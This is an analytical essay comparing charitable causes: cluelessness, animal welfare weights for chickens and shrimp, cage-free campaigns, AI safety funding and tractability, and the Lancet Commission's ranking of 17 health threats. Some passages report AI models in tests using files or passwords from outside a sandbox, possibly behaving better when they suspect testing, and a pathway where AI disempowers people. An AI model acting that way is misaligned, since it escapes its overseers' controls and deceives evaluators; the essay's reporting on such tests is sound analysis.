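Even a perfect trial measures only the effects that researchers follow up. A child saved from malaria grows up, works, eats meat, burns fuel and perhaps has children. The parents might have fewer children because this one survived. Over centuries, these indirect effects could matter far more than the one life that GiveWell counts. Philosophers call our inability to predict them "cluelessness".

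Some of these effects cancel out. Delivering nets changes who meets whom and might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but not delivering them is just as likely to. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out that other effects don't cancel so neatly. There are good reasons both for thinking a larger population would help later generations and for thinking it would harm them, and there is no obvious way to weigh them against each other.

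Suppose a donation saves one life, and its side effects are worth either 100 lives gained or 100 lost. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the side effects cancel out in expectation, and the donation is still worth one life. If the odds are 51 to 49 in favour of harm, the side effects are an expected loss of two lives, and the donation does more harm than good in expectation. Nobody can estimate the odds precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

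Longtermists sometimes reply that it is better to aim at long-run effects directly, by preventing extinction, but whether a grant will make extinction less likely is also uncertain. Techniques that keep an AI system under control also make it easier to sell, which may speed up development. Strict rules in one country may move AI development to a less careful country. In her model of risk-reduction projects, Duffy gave many of them only a 55% chance of doing good if they had any effect.

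Cluelessness therefore affects both causes, but it concerns different things. Nets clearly benefit the child, though their later effects are unclear. The benefit of avoiding extinction from AI may also be clear, at least to someone who expects the future to be good, but it is unclear whether a particular grant helps. A donor who cares only about people alive today can ignore most of the side effects of nets, since they fall on later generations, but would still have to worry that an AI grant could backfire within their own lifetime.

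## Animal welfare research and the comparison with AI risk

Almost every comparison so far has counted only people. Animals are so numerous that giving them even a small weight can change which cause ranks first.

| Animals | Killed per year |
|---|---|
| Farmed land animals | 88 billion |
| Farmed fish | 78–171 billion |
| Farmed shrimp | 300–620 billion |
| Wild-caught fish | 1.1–2.2 trillion |
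| Wild-caught shrimp | 6.5–66 trillion |

The figure for land animals, most of them chickens, is for 2024 and comes from Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026). It rose 1.85% that year, about twice as fast as the human population. Fisheries report their catch by weight, so the other numbers are much rougher. Sentient Media, for example, gives a range of 3 to 6 billion wild fish a day.

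Donors worldwide spend perhaps a few hundred million dollars a year on farmed animals, less than a tenth of a cent for each one killed. They spend far less on wild animals. Legal protection is also often weak, and about 70% of farmed fish have none at slaughter.

The case for ranking animal welfare near or above AI risk is that the harm to animals is enormous and certainly happening, and that efforts to reduce it get very little money. Few people dispute the number of farmed animals; the disagreement is about how much an animal's suffering counts.

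### Estimating what animals can feel

Researchers first estimate the probability that a species is sentient, meaning that it can feel anything at all. They look for behaviour such as guarding a wound or giving up food to avoid a shock, and for nerves and brain structures that process injury. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* gives average estimates of 93% for pigs, 88% for chickens, 45% for salmon and 30% for ants. These estimates are very uncertain, with a range of 8% to 91% for salmon.

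The next step is to estimate how intense the animal's feelings could be if it is sentient. Researchers can't measure this directly, so they list traits that might go with stronger feelings and build models that turn the list into a number. Some models count the traits, and others rely on the number of neurons. Rethink Priorities did this for 11 farmed species, combined the results of several models, and adjusted them for the probability of sentience. For example, if an animal has a 50% chance of being sentient, and its feelings would be a tenth as intense as a human's if it is, its welfare range would be 5% of a human's.

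The table shows some of the results, which *What is a welfare range?* reproduces, as percentages of a human's range.

| Species | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Median | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 0.2% | 33% | 87% |
| Bees | 0% | 7.1% | 46% |
| Salmon | 0% | 5.6% | 51% |
| Crayfish | 0% | 3.8% | 49% |
| Shrimp | 0% | 3.1% | 115% |

The zeros reflect the chance that these animals feel nothing. The model also gives a 5% chance that a shrimp can feel more than a person can. All the figures assume that only pleasure and pain matter to welfare, and that the worst pain is as bad as the best pleasure is good.

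About 27 billion chickens are alive at any time, equivalent to 9 billion people when weighted by the median for chickens. Suppose that, for each of these 9 billion human equivalents, a year on a farm is a tenth as bad as a year of healthy life is good for a person. Chicken farming would then do as much harm each year as the loss of 900 million healthy years of human life. The AI experts' forecast implied 96 million expected deaths from an AI catastrophe, or 5.8 billion years of life lost if each victim had 60 years left. Chicken farming would do that much harm in about six and a half years.

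### The dispute over shrimp

Rethink Priorities notes that few studies have tested whether shrimp are sentient, and that some researchers doubt the positive results. Its quiz for donors, the Donor Compass, includes an option for people who think animals matter "much less than humans", which sets a shrimp's weight at 0.1% of a human's. In the discussion of the quiz's launch, Vasco Grilo objected that this is still far too high for many reasonable people. A shrimp has about a millionth as many neurons as a person, so someone who thinks welfare is proportional to the number of neurons would give it a weight of about 0.0001%. According to Grilo, MacAskill is among those whose best guess is well below 0.1%.

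Suppose that $1,000 of equipment to stun shrimp before slaughter spares a million of them ten minutes of intense pain each. These numbers are invented for illustration. The same $1,000 spent on bednets saves a quarter of a child's life, or about 15 years. How the two compare depends heavily on the weight given to a shrimp's pain.

| Weight of a shrimp | Equivalent human pain prevented | How bad the pain must be to match bednets |
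|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 215 days | 25 times as bad as losing the same amount of healthy life |
| 0.1% | 7 days | 790 times |
| 1 in a million | 10 minutes | 790,000 times |

Someone might accept that a day of agony is as bad as losing 25 days of healthy life, but hardly anyone would accept that it is as bad as losing 790,000 days, which is over 2,000 years.

Much of the dispute is about how quickly welfare ranges shrink as neuron counts fall. Grilo finds that raising the relative neuron count to the power of 0.188 roughly reproduces the welfare ranges in a book by Bob Fischer, who led Rethink Priorities' work on the subject. That formula gives shrimp about 7% of the human range. A power of 0.5 (the square root) gives 0.1%, and a power of 1 gives one in a million. No experiment could settle which power is right. Using neuron counts also has the awkward implication that elephants, which have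 about three times as many neurons as people, have a larger welfare range. But the trait lists may overrate simple animals, since a reflex can look like a response to pain.

Averaging the possible weights doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the unit. If a donor thinks there is a 10% chance that the right weight is 3.1% and a 90% chance that it is one in a million, the average is about 0.31%. If the donor instead asks how many shrimp a person is worth, the same beliefs give a 10% chance of 32 and a 90% chance of a million. The average is then about 900,000, which makes a shrimp worth roughly 1.1 millionths of a person, almost 3,000 times less than the first average. Philosophers call this the two envelopes problem. A donor can avoid it only by deciding which unit stays fixed, for instance by treating the value of human experience as known and the value of a shrimp's as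 unknown.

### What cage-free campaigns achieve

The evidence for hen campaigns is much better. Campaigners persuade companies to pledge to stop buying eggs from caged hens, then press them to keep their pledges. Animal Charity Evaluators' *What is the effect of cage-free corporate outreach on egg-laying hens’ welfare?* cites early forecasts that companies would keep between 48% and 84% of their pledges. But by August 2025, companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges due by 2024, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*. The share of US hens living outside cages reached 45.7% that year. In 2015, about 5% of US eggs were cage-free, according to *Cage-free in the US*.

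The 92% counts companies, so it would exaggerate progress if the companies that use the most eggs were slower to comply, as a reader of *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments* pointed out. Pledges due in 2025 have also gone less well, especially in Asia. *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, names ten international companies that had not confirmed meeting their pledges there. The hotel group IHG reports that 99.2% of its US hotels comply, but none in Greater China. Unilever, which Food Processing had listed among the companies that campaigners praised in 2025, now says it will end its global commitment.

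Production can also move abroad. Animal Policy International's *EU Egg Imports* (2026) estimates that nine in ten eggs and egg products imported into the EU come from caged hens. The value of all egg imports rose from about €40 million in 2021 to €336 million in 2025. The imports involve around nine million caged hens, a small fraction of the EU's own flock.

It is also unclear how much of the progress came from campaigns. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* notes that the EU banned the barest cages from 2012 and that ten US states restrict cages or the sale of eggs from caged hens. If a law would have freed hens from cages five years after a campaign did, the campaign deserves credit for only those five years.

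Estimates of hens helped per dollar vary for this reason and others. Rethink Priorities' *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar* gives averages for campaigns from 2005 to 2018 and warns that an extra dollar may do less. *Cost-effectiveness of corporate campaigns for chicken* cuts an earlier figure of 54 hen-years per dollar to 10.8. Animal Charity Evaluators' *The Humane League* estimates that the charity's work to hold companies to their pledges helps about 11 hens per dollar. Mills and Sweeney (2025), writing for The Humane League, give a lower figure of two hens per dollar for its cage-free campaigns.

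These figures make it possible to work out how much a hen has to matter for the campaigns to match other causes. Suppose each hen gains one year outside a cage, that this does her a tenth as much good, after weighting, as a healthy year does a person, and that saving a human life adds 60 years. The weight at which the two are equal is:

60 ÷ (0.1 × hens per dollar × cost of saving a human life)

The AI columns use the earlier costs of $5,900 and $1,000 per life.

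| Hens helped per dollar | To match bednets | To match AI work, superforecasters' forecast | To match AI work, AI experts' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5% | 5.1% | 30% |
| 11 | 1.4% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Hen campaigns come out ahead in every comparison with Rethink Priorities' median weight of 33%, though only narrowly in one, and behind in every comparison with a weight of about 0.26%, based on neuron counts. Rethink Priorities' range of 0.2% to 87% includes both weights. Someone who counts future generations would also need to consider how AI affects humanity's long-run future and the animals in it.

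### Ranking humans far higher

Some people accept that chickens feel pain but still give them a much lower weight, because they think pleasure and pain are only part of what makes a life go well. People also have plans, friendships and projects that take decades. On that view, comparing feelings alone understates how bad it is to lose a human life. If this makes a human year worth ten times as much, the median weight for a hen falls from 33% to 3.3%. At 11 hens per dollar, the campaigns still do more good per dollar than bednets. They also beat AI work under the superforecasters' forecast, but not under the AI experts'. At two hens per dollar, they do less good than bednets or than AI work under either forecast.

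Others think people have stronger duties to members of their own species regardless of how much each can feel. A government might reason this way about its citizens. Critics reply that species is an arbitrary place to draw the line, much like race or nationality, and that infants, like animals, have no long-term projects.

The people who produce the weights may also lean towards animals. In the discussion at Rethink Priorities, Nick Laing complained that about half of the team comparing causes had been strong advocates for animal welfare, while none seemed to specialise in global health. Marcus Davis, who runs the organisation, answered that Laing had misidentified the main contributors. He added that he considers no organisation in effective altruism unbiased on this question, including his own, and that this is why it publishes its assumptions. Publishing them lets a sceptical donor replace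 a 33% weight with a lower one, but it doesn't show which weight is right.

### Wild animals

Ecologists estimate that there are about 50 billion wild birds and 20 quadrillion ants, so wild animals would dominate the total if small creatures counted for much. Donors can do very little yet to help animals on this scale. Governments have used bait to vaccinate foxes against rabies, and some cities give pigeons contraceptives, but mainly for people's benefit. It is unclear whether such programmes leave wild animals better off overall, since healthier foxes, for example, eat more mice.

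It isn't clear whether most wild animals have good lives. Many species produce hundreds or thousands of young, nearly all of which starve or get eaten within days, and some people conclude from this that nature contains far more suffering than happiness. Others reply that animals that die this young may not yet be able to feel much, and that survivors may be reasonably comfortable most of the time. Saving a wild habitat could therefore be very good or very bad for the animals in it.

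The same doubt affects farm campaigns. Grilo estimates that moving hens from cages to barns saves about half a square metre of cropland for a year per kilogram of eggs, which changes how many ants and termites live in the soil. He thinks this change could matter more than the benefit to the hens, but doesn't know whether it is good or bad. Duffy replied for Rethink Priorities that nobody has a framework for modelling such effects, so the organisation leaves them out. That is reasonable for now, but it leaves the overall effect of hen campaigns uncertain.

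### What AI could do to animals

Human extinction would end factory farming. *The future will be weirder than that* predicts that a misaligned superintelligence would destroy all life on Earth, which would also end wild animals' suffering. Whether keeping humanity alive helps animals therefore depends on what people would go on to do.

By Rethink Priorities' median estimates, the 27 billion chickens and 230 billion farmed shrimp alive at any moment are equivalent to about 16 billion people. If a year on a farm is a tenth as bad for them as a healthy year is good for a person, human happiness still outweighs their suffering five to one. If it is more than half as bad, their suffering outweighs human happiness, and human survival without farming reform makes the world worse. The threshold is lower for someone who gives extra weight to suffering. This argument supports AI work that also improves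 how people treat animals more than it supports extinction.

Advanced AI might get rid of farms by making cultivated meat, which producers grow from cells, cheap and good. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* puts the chance that AI leads to cultivated meat at 80%, but the chance that it or another animal-free method then supplies most meat at only 40%:

0.8 × 0.4 = 32%

It argues that AI would make ordinary meat cheaper too. If a rich person can eat either kind for about $10 a year, price won't determine the choice, and many people prefer food that seems natural. Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger, gives cultivated meat a 70% chance of winning instead, which raises the total to 56%. Both estimates assume that humans much like today's still exist. AI could also improve conditions on farms, since doing so would cost a very rich society almost nothing. Plant Based News' *AI Caught In ‘Tug-Of-War’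 Between Animal Agriculture And Advocacy* describes systems that already monitor farm animals' health, along with fears that the same technology will make farming more intensive.

Many people who work on AI safety think this debate underestimates how strange the future would be. They think an economy run by AI would have little use for farms, because robots and digital minds don't eat. For example, a company that wanted to mine Venus would send machines rather than make the planet habitable for human miners and the chickens they would eat. *The future will be weirder than that* argues that there is no plausible world in which transformative AI arrives and factory farming persists.

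Even a small chance that animal farming persists could matter a great deal. *Intergalactic Torture Chambers* calculates that farming on today's scale across 1,000 worlds would kill about 80 trillion land animals a year. A writer at Open Philanthropy doubted that people would export farms to space, since they would be a cumbersome way to feed a colony. Eckerström Liedholm, a researcher at the charity Wild Animal Initiative, gives only about a 30% chance that AI that goes well for humans will also go well for wild animals. One reason is that developers will probably align AI with something close to present human values, which allow for a lot of animal suffering.

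Donors who care about animals get conflicting advice on timing. *TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* (2026) argues that AI could make later work against factory farming 2 to 10 times as cost-effective, so the movement should save money and build skills now. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* suggests that advocates might instead concentrate on immediate results, since circumstances could change before plans that take five years or more are complete. Saving makes sense if people will still control the food system after AI transforms it, while freeing hens from cages next year would help them whether or not people keep that control.

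## What past efforts show about how far each risk can be reduced

Tractability, or how much of a problem extra resources would remove, is the least measured of the three factors used to rank causes. Researchers can get some idea of scale from forecasts and can measure neglectedness by adding up budgets, but to measure tractability they need to know what would have happened if people had spent a different amount. Trials can show this for mosquito nets, but researchers have to guess for a catastrophe that has never happened.

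Guesses about how far AI risk can be reduced vary a lot. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that $1 billion prevents 1% of AI catastrophes. Donors expect to spend about $1.85 billion on AI safety in 2026, so doubling that would prevent just under 2%, which is near the bottom of 80,000 Hours' range of 1% to 100%. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds a much larger effect in a model of an AI company that uses 50% of its computing power to make AI more capable, 5% to research safety and 45% to serve customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety, most of it early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. But this result depends on how quickly safety research makes AI safer, which nobody has measured.

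### Money and people

The figures in this table cover such different things that only the large gaps mean much.

| Cause | Annual spending | What the spending covers | Full-time workers | Who the workers are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $566 million (2025), $1.85 billion expected (2026) | 13 funders | 1,100 (2025) | Staff of AI safety organisations and teams |
| Biosecurity | $2.8 billion (2024) | Main US funds for emergency drugs, vaccines and stockpiles | About 4 | UN unit supporting the bioweapons treaty |
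| Nuclear risk | $2.5 billion (2024) | US work against proliferation | 2,500 | International Atomic Energy Agency, which also promotes nuclear power |
| Climate change | $1.9 trillion (2023) | Public and private investment | 16 million (2023) | Renewable energy workers |
| Global health | $39 billion (2025) | Health aid, without countries' own budgets | Over 8,000 | World Health Organization |
| Farmed animals | A few hundred million dollars | Donors | Perhaps 3,000 | Rough guess, at $100,000 of spending per job |

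The climate figures come from the Climate Policy Initiative and the International Renewable Energy Agency, and the health aid figure from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. Most of the 16 million climate workers make or install equipment such as solar panels. A single environmental charity may be a fairer comparison. 80,000 Hours thinks a "few thousand" people work on the most important risks from AI, about as many as the 3,000–4,000 it says the Nature Conservancy employs.

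The AI spending figures are sums from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The sums include some money twice, because some funders give through others, and more than half of the 2026 total is a $1 billion budget at Coefficient Giving that also covers other catastrophic risks. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* is the source for the 1,100 workers, up from 400 in 2022. One reader objected that the count misses people who work on safety at organisations that don't describe themselves as safety organisations. It also includes only 40 technical staff at Anthropic, whereas Anthropic's *Policy* page says that hundreds of its people work on safeguards. Even so, Olson (2026) estimates in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

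The spending figures leave out AI developers' own spending on safety, which could be as much as donors give. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The company spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). If half of that was for research and the July week was typical, safety work used about $270 million of computing in six months, or $540 million a year. That is nearly as much as all 13 funders gave in 2025, and it doesn't include salaries.

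If three developers each spent around $600 million a year, counting their spending would roughly double the 2026 total. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar would then do half as much good, which would lower AI's score on 80,000 Hours' scale by only about 0.6 points. But developers have little reason to pay for outside checks on themselves or for campaigns to regulate them, so that work may be as neglected as the donor figures suggest.

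Growth in spending matters more. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites Ord's estimate that the world spent $10–50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. If nothing else had changed, an extra dollar in 2026 would do between a 37th and a 185th as much good as one did in 2020. The real decline is probably smaller, because researchers can now study systems that didn't exist in 2020 and there are more useful projects to fund.

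### Four problems that people reduced

In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign against smallpox, the disease was killing about 2 million people a year. The last natural case came ten years later. The campaign cost about $300 million, so if it ended the disease even ten years sooner than otherwise, it saved lives for around $15 each in the dollars of the time. Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate. It caused a visible rash, no animal carried it, and one dose of a cheap vaccine protected people for years. Health workers could find a case, vaccinate everyone nearby and see whether the outbreak stopped. The WHO had also started a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955, but gave it up in 1969, partly because mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticides.

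The Montreal Protocol is the usual example of a treaty that worked. Scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs, gases used in fridges and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. They reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the treaty in 1987. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals it bans. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, backed international limits in 1986, when it expected it could sell substitutes. Scientists can also detect cheating from air samples. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

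The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. The US and the Soviet Union owned nearly all of them, so two governments could agree on most of the cut. Satellites could see missile silos, and each side's inspectors visited the other's bases. The end of the Cold War probably mattered more than this monitoring, since neither government still wanted so many weapons, but inspections let each disarm without trusting the other. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons had no inspections, which helped the Soviet Union keep its programme secret.

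Solar power spread without needing a treaty. In the mid-1970s panels cost about $100 per watt in today's money, and they now cost well under 50 cents. The price has fallen by about a fifth each time the total capacity ever made has doubled. Governments in Japan, Germany and China paid for much of the early growth, and later buyers chose solar because it was cheap. Carbon dioxide emissions from energy still reached a record in 2024 because demand for energy kept growing.

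These are four successes that people remember, so they are weak evidence of how often such efforts work. They are more useful for seeing what made success possible.

### Which of these advantages AI has

AI has few leading developers, just as CFCs had few leading producers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. But none of the three is Chinese, and a rival can copy a training method much more easily than a missile base.

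It is partly possible to verify a slowdown in AI development. Training the most advanced models takes enormous numbers of chips, and Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Counting the chips isn't enough, because the same chips can run safety research or train a more dangerous model. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log what each job is for and publish the totals. In their example, a slowdown would cut the share of computing used to make AI more capable from 66% to 20%. They argue that companies could cheat the basic version, but that stricter audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 20% might be using 26%, which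 is still far below 66%. Someone would have to do these audits, and Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data.

Nobody yet has a cheap substitute for risky AI, meaning AI that is just as useful but reliably safe. Some protections are affordable, though. OpenAI now monitors its most capable models much more closely, which takes about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A rich company can absorb that expense, as OpenAI says it will, but a company struggling to keep up with its rivals would be tempted to skip the monitoring. Solar power spread because it saved buyers money, whereas most of the benefit of monitoring goes to people other than the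 company paying for it.

The biggest difference is that health workers could measure progress against smallpox by counting cases, while an AI system with dangerous aims might show no sign of them until it had the power to act on them.

### What AI safety has achieved so far

Governments have begun to regulate AI. California's SB 53 took effect in 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, calls the law far weaker than SB 1047, which the state's governor vetoed in 2024. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. These laws are too new for anyone to know how much they change what companies do.

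Companies have a mixed record of keeping their promises. OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI, but Fortune (2024) reported that the team never got close to that share and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic weakened its main safety policy in February 2026 under competitive pressure. It also reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run of one kind in August, after researchers rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" under the company's own rules. If that is accurate, a voluntary policy can sometimes stop a company from doing something profitable.

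The clearest progress on AI risk is in tests. Anthropic puts its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment they are not supposed to leave, and records how often they use files or passwords from outside it. The rate fell from 39% of scenarios for Claude Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, as Help Net Security reported that month in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. This is good evidence that developers can reduce a bad behaviour once they can measure it.

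Mythos 5.2 broke the rules one-thirteenth as often as Mythos 5 in testing, but the risk of catastrophe may not have fallen as much. The model may behave better because it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an early version considered the possibility in 96% of cases. People also use newer models more widely and for more important work. If companies put Mythos 5.2 in twenty times as many risky situations as Mythos 5, it would break the rules more often in total.

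Tests can also miss rare failures. A model that behaves well in all of 1,000 test scenarios could still misbehave in up to about 0.3% of similar cases. At a million tasks a day, that is up to about 3,000 failures, and one might be enough for a catastrophe. Warhead numbers are a misleading measure of risk for a similar reason. They fell by 83%, but about 12,000 warheads remain, and the largest war that Xia and colleagues modelled would use only 4,400.

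### Whether AI policy is easier to change now

One argument for spending on AI policy now is that it seems unusually easy to influence. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention after Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, after which the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. DuPont changed its position only a year before the Montreal Protocol, so industry support can matter a great deal.

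Competition is the main reason for doubt. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from Anthropic's stock-market filing that the company won't slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still go as fast as possible until they do. Anthropic says that only governments can set rules for the whole industry. But governments can be slow. 80,000 Hours points out that about 50 years passed between the first scientific warnings about global warming and the Paris Agreement.

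The target is also less clear than it was for CFCs, where governments could list the chemicals they wanted to ban. Dean and Larsen need a separate supplement to propose a boundary between research that makes AI more capable and other research.

I think recent events are good evidence that governments will pass more AI laws, but much weaker evidence that those laws will greatly reduce the risk. Policy work could still be worthwhile. Suppose a $10 million campaign raises the chance of a strong international agreement by one percentage point, and the agreement would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. The campaign would then reduce risk ten times as much per dollar as Greaves and MacAskill assume for AI work. If it raised the chance by only a tenth of a point, the reduction per dollar would match their assumption.

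### Safety work that speeds up AI

Some safety research has probably made AI arrive sooner. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei and other safety researchers trained larger and larger language models, and his team worked out the "scaling laws" that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. Developers then used these laws to plan much bigger models. Safety researchers also helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, which made chatbots useful enough to sell. Paul Christiano, who helped develop that method, has argued that it sped up progress only modestly because companies would soon have done something similar.

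Even a moderate chance of backfiring greatly reduces the value of a project. A project with a 55% chance of lowering the risk and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount is worth a tenth as much as one certain to lower it by that amount. Gan finds that a company loses little by committing a fixed share of its computing to safety research before anyone knows how well that research works, unless the research also makes AI more capable.

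Donors can avoid some of this danger by choosing carefully which research to fund. Companies will probably pay for research that makes their models follow instructions better. A method for auditing a rival's computing records does much less to improve anyone's product, though it will reduce the risk only if companies or governments agree to use it.

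## Models that put all causes on one scale

Malaria researchers count deaths, cage-free campaigners count hens, and forecasters of AI catastrophe give probabilities. Comparing these directly requires a common unit and an estimate of how much of it each cause could produce. Two large attempts appeared in 2026. A commission of health experts compared 17 threats in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), and Rethink Priorities built a model that divides donations among funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk.

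### The Lancet Commission's 17 threats

The medical journal The Lancet announced its Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health in December 2022, and the Commission presented its report in Berlin in October 2026. Christopher Murray, one of the Commission's two chairs, runs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which supplied a new analysis of 204 countries and territories. According to Europa Press's *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026), the Commission examined hundreds of possible threats and kept 17 that governments, funders and industry could realistically act on.

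*Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) lists the 17 threats the Commission identified. The Commission set two apart, malicious AI and nuclear conflict followed by famine, because they have "extinction potential". The other 15 are air pollution, antimicrobial resistance, childhood malnutrition, climate change, the collapse of health aid, conventional war, heavy drinking, high blood pressure, income inequality, low education, natural pandemics, obesity, poor mental health, smoking and unhealthy ageing. The Commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes as too unlikely this century, and "mirror life" (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) because nobody can yet quantify the danger.

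Each of the 15 threats had to reach a billion DALYs between 2025 and 2100, or about two Covid-19 pandemics. Accounts differ on which losses counted. Dockrill describes them as health loss that people could avoid. According to Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, Natalia Kanem, the other chair, described them as the loss in the Commission's reference scenario. By Kanem's description, a threat could qualify even if nobody could do much about it.

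To rank the threats, the Commission modelled a plausible best future and a plausible worst one for each and took the difference. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* calls the result "cumulative expected amenable" DALYs. For climate change, the best future has about 1.8°C of warming and the worst has 4.4°C. Europa Press gives these results:

| Threat | Avoidable DALYs, 2025–2100 |
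|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 billion |
| Low education | 16.1 billion |
| Income inequality | 13.8 billion |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 billion |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 billion |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion |

Obesity, which here includes poor diet and lack of exercise, comes first by a wide margin. It already harms a huge number of people every year, and the Commission expects it to get worse. The climate figure is low partly because it covers only direct harm that researchers can measure today, such as harm from heat and air pollution. It excludes displacement, drought and everything after 2100.

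The rows can't be added together, because the Commission calculated each threat separately. Someone with obesity and high blood pressure who dies of a heart attack could appear under both.

### What a DALY leaves out

Low education ranks second partly because fewer births mean fewer DALYs, since people who are never born can't fall ill. Dockrill explains that more schooling would reduce the burden of disease both by making people healthier and by slowing population growth. The Commission's baseline forecast is 246 billion DALYs by 2100, or roughly a third of a year of healthy life lost per person per year. If 100 million fewer people of average health were born around 2050, that total would fall by about 1.8 billion. This is almost as much as the figure for climate change, though nobody would be healthier and a total utilitarian would not count it as a gain.

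Extinction makes the problem worse. If everyone died in 2050, there would be no obesity, depression or heart disease afterwards, so a model that only added up illness could show a very healthy second half of the century. The Commission can avoid this only by counting the years the dead would have lived, and its result then depends on how many years it counts. Its estimate for nuclear conflict works out at about 70 DALYs for each of the 133 million deaths avoided. This is more than most people have left to live, possibly because health statisticians measure lost years against a very long ideal lifespan and because a famine would also harm its survivors.

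DALYs also exclude animals and political freedom, so neither factory farming nor a bloodless dictatorship can appear in the ranking, however bad it is.

### Where the AI figure comes from

The Commission had no historical record of AI catastrophes to model, so it relied on forecasts. It used two probabilities of extinction by 2100, 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from AI experts, which Anderson traces to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Cribb (2026) says in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* that forecasters collectively put the risk at 10%, but Anderson's numbers match the tournament's published results.

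These forecasts were four years old when the Commission reported, and the tournament's participants had underestimated AI progress. There is a good case for a figure above 3%. The tournament's AI experts gave estimates as high as 6% if transformative AI arrived by 2070. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, though that is one insider's view.

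The "malicious AI" category includes loss of control as well as misuse. Cribb quotes a passage from the report that describes one pathway in which an AI system adopts subgoals that lead it to disempower or eliminate people. The category also includes AI-designed plagues, attacks on governments and financial systems, and AI errors spreading through medicine and food supply. A donor therefore can't use the 10.4 billion figure to decide whether to work on misuse or on loss of control.

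The Commission's categories avoid some double counting. A pandemic that someone started with AI's help belongs under malicious AI, because the pandemic category covers only natural pandemics. But a pathogen engineered without AI has no obvious place on the list.

### Extinction risk in years of life

A rough calculation, which is not the Commission's, helps to show how much the probability matters. About 8.2 billion people are alive, and they have perhaps 40 years left on average:

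8.2 billion × 40 years = 328 billion life-years

Multiplying this by the chance of extinction gives the expected loss. The last column uses Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that spending $1 billion prevents 1% of AI catastrophes.

| Chance of extinction from AI | Expected loss | Cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (superforecasters) | 1.3 billion life-years | $76 |
| 3% (AI experts) | 9.8 billion | $10 |
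| 10% (Hubinger's minimum) | 33 billion | $3 |

Bednets save a child's life for about $4,000. If the child lives another 60 years, that is $67 per life-year, slightly better than AI work if the risk of extinction is 0.4%, as the superforecasters estimate. If the donor counts lives instead of years, AI work is better, at about $3,000 per life. Neither measure is obviously right, and they give different rankings because most victims of an extinction would be older than the children nets protect, so they would lose fewer years each.

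The calculation leaves out catastrophes that kill many people but not everyone. The AI experts gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity, including a 3% chance of extinction. If the catastrophes in the remaining 9% each killed 820 million people, they would add another 3 billion life-years to the expected loss.

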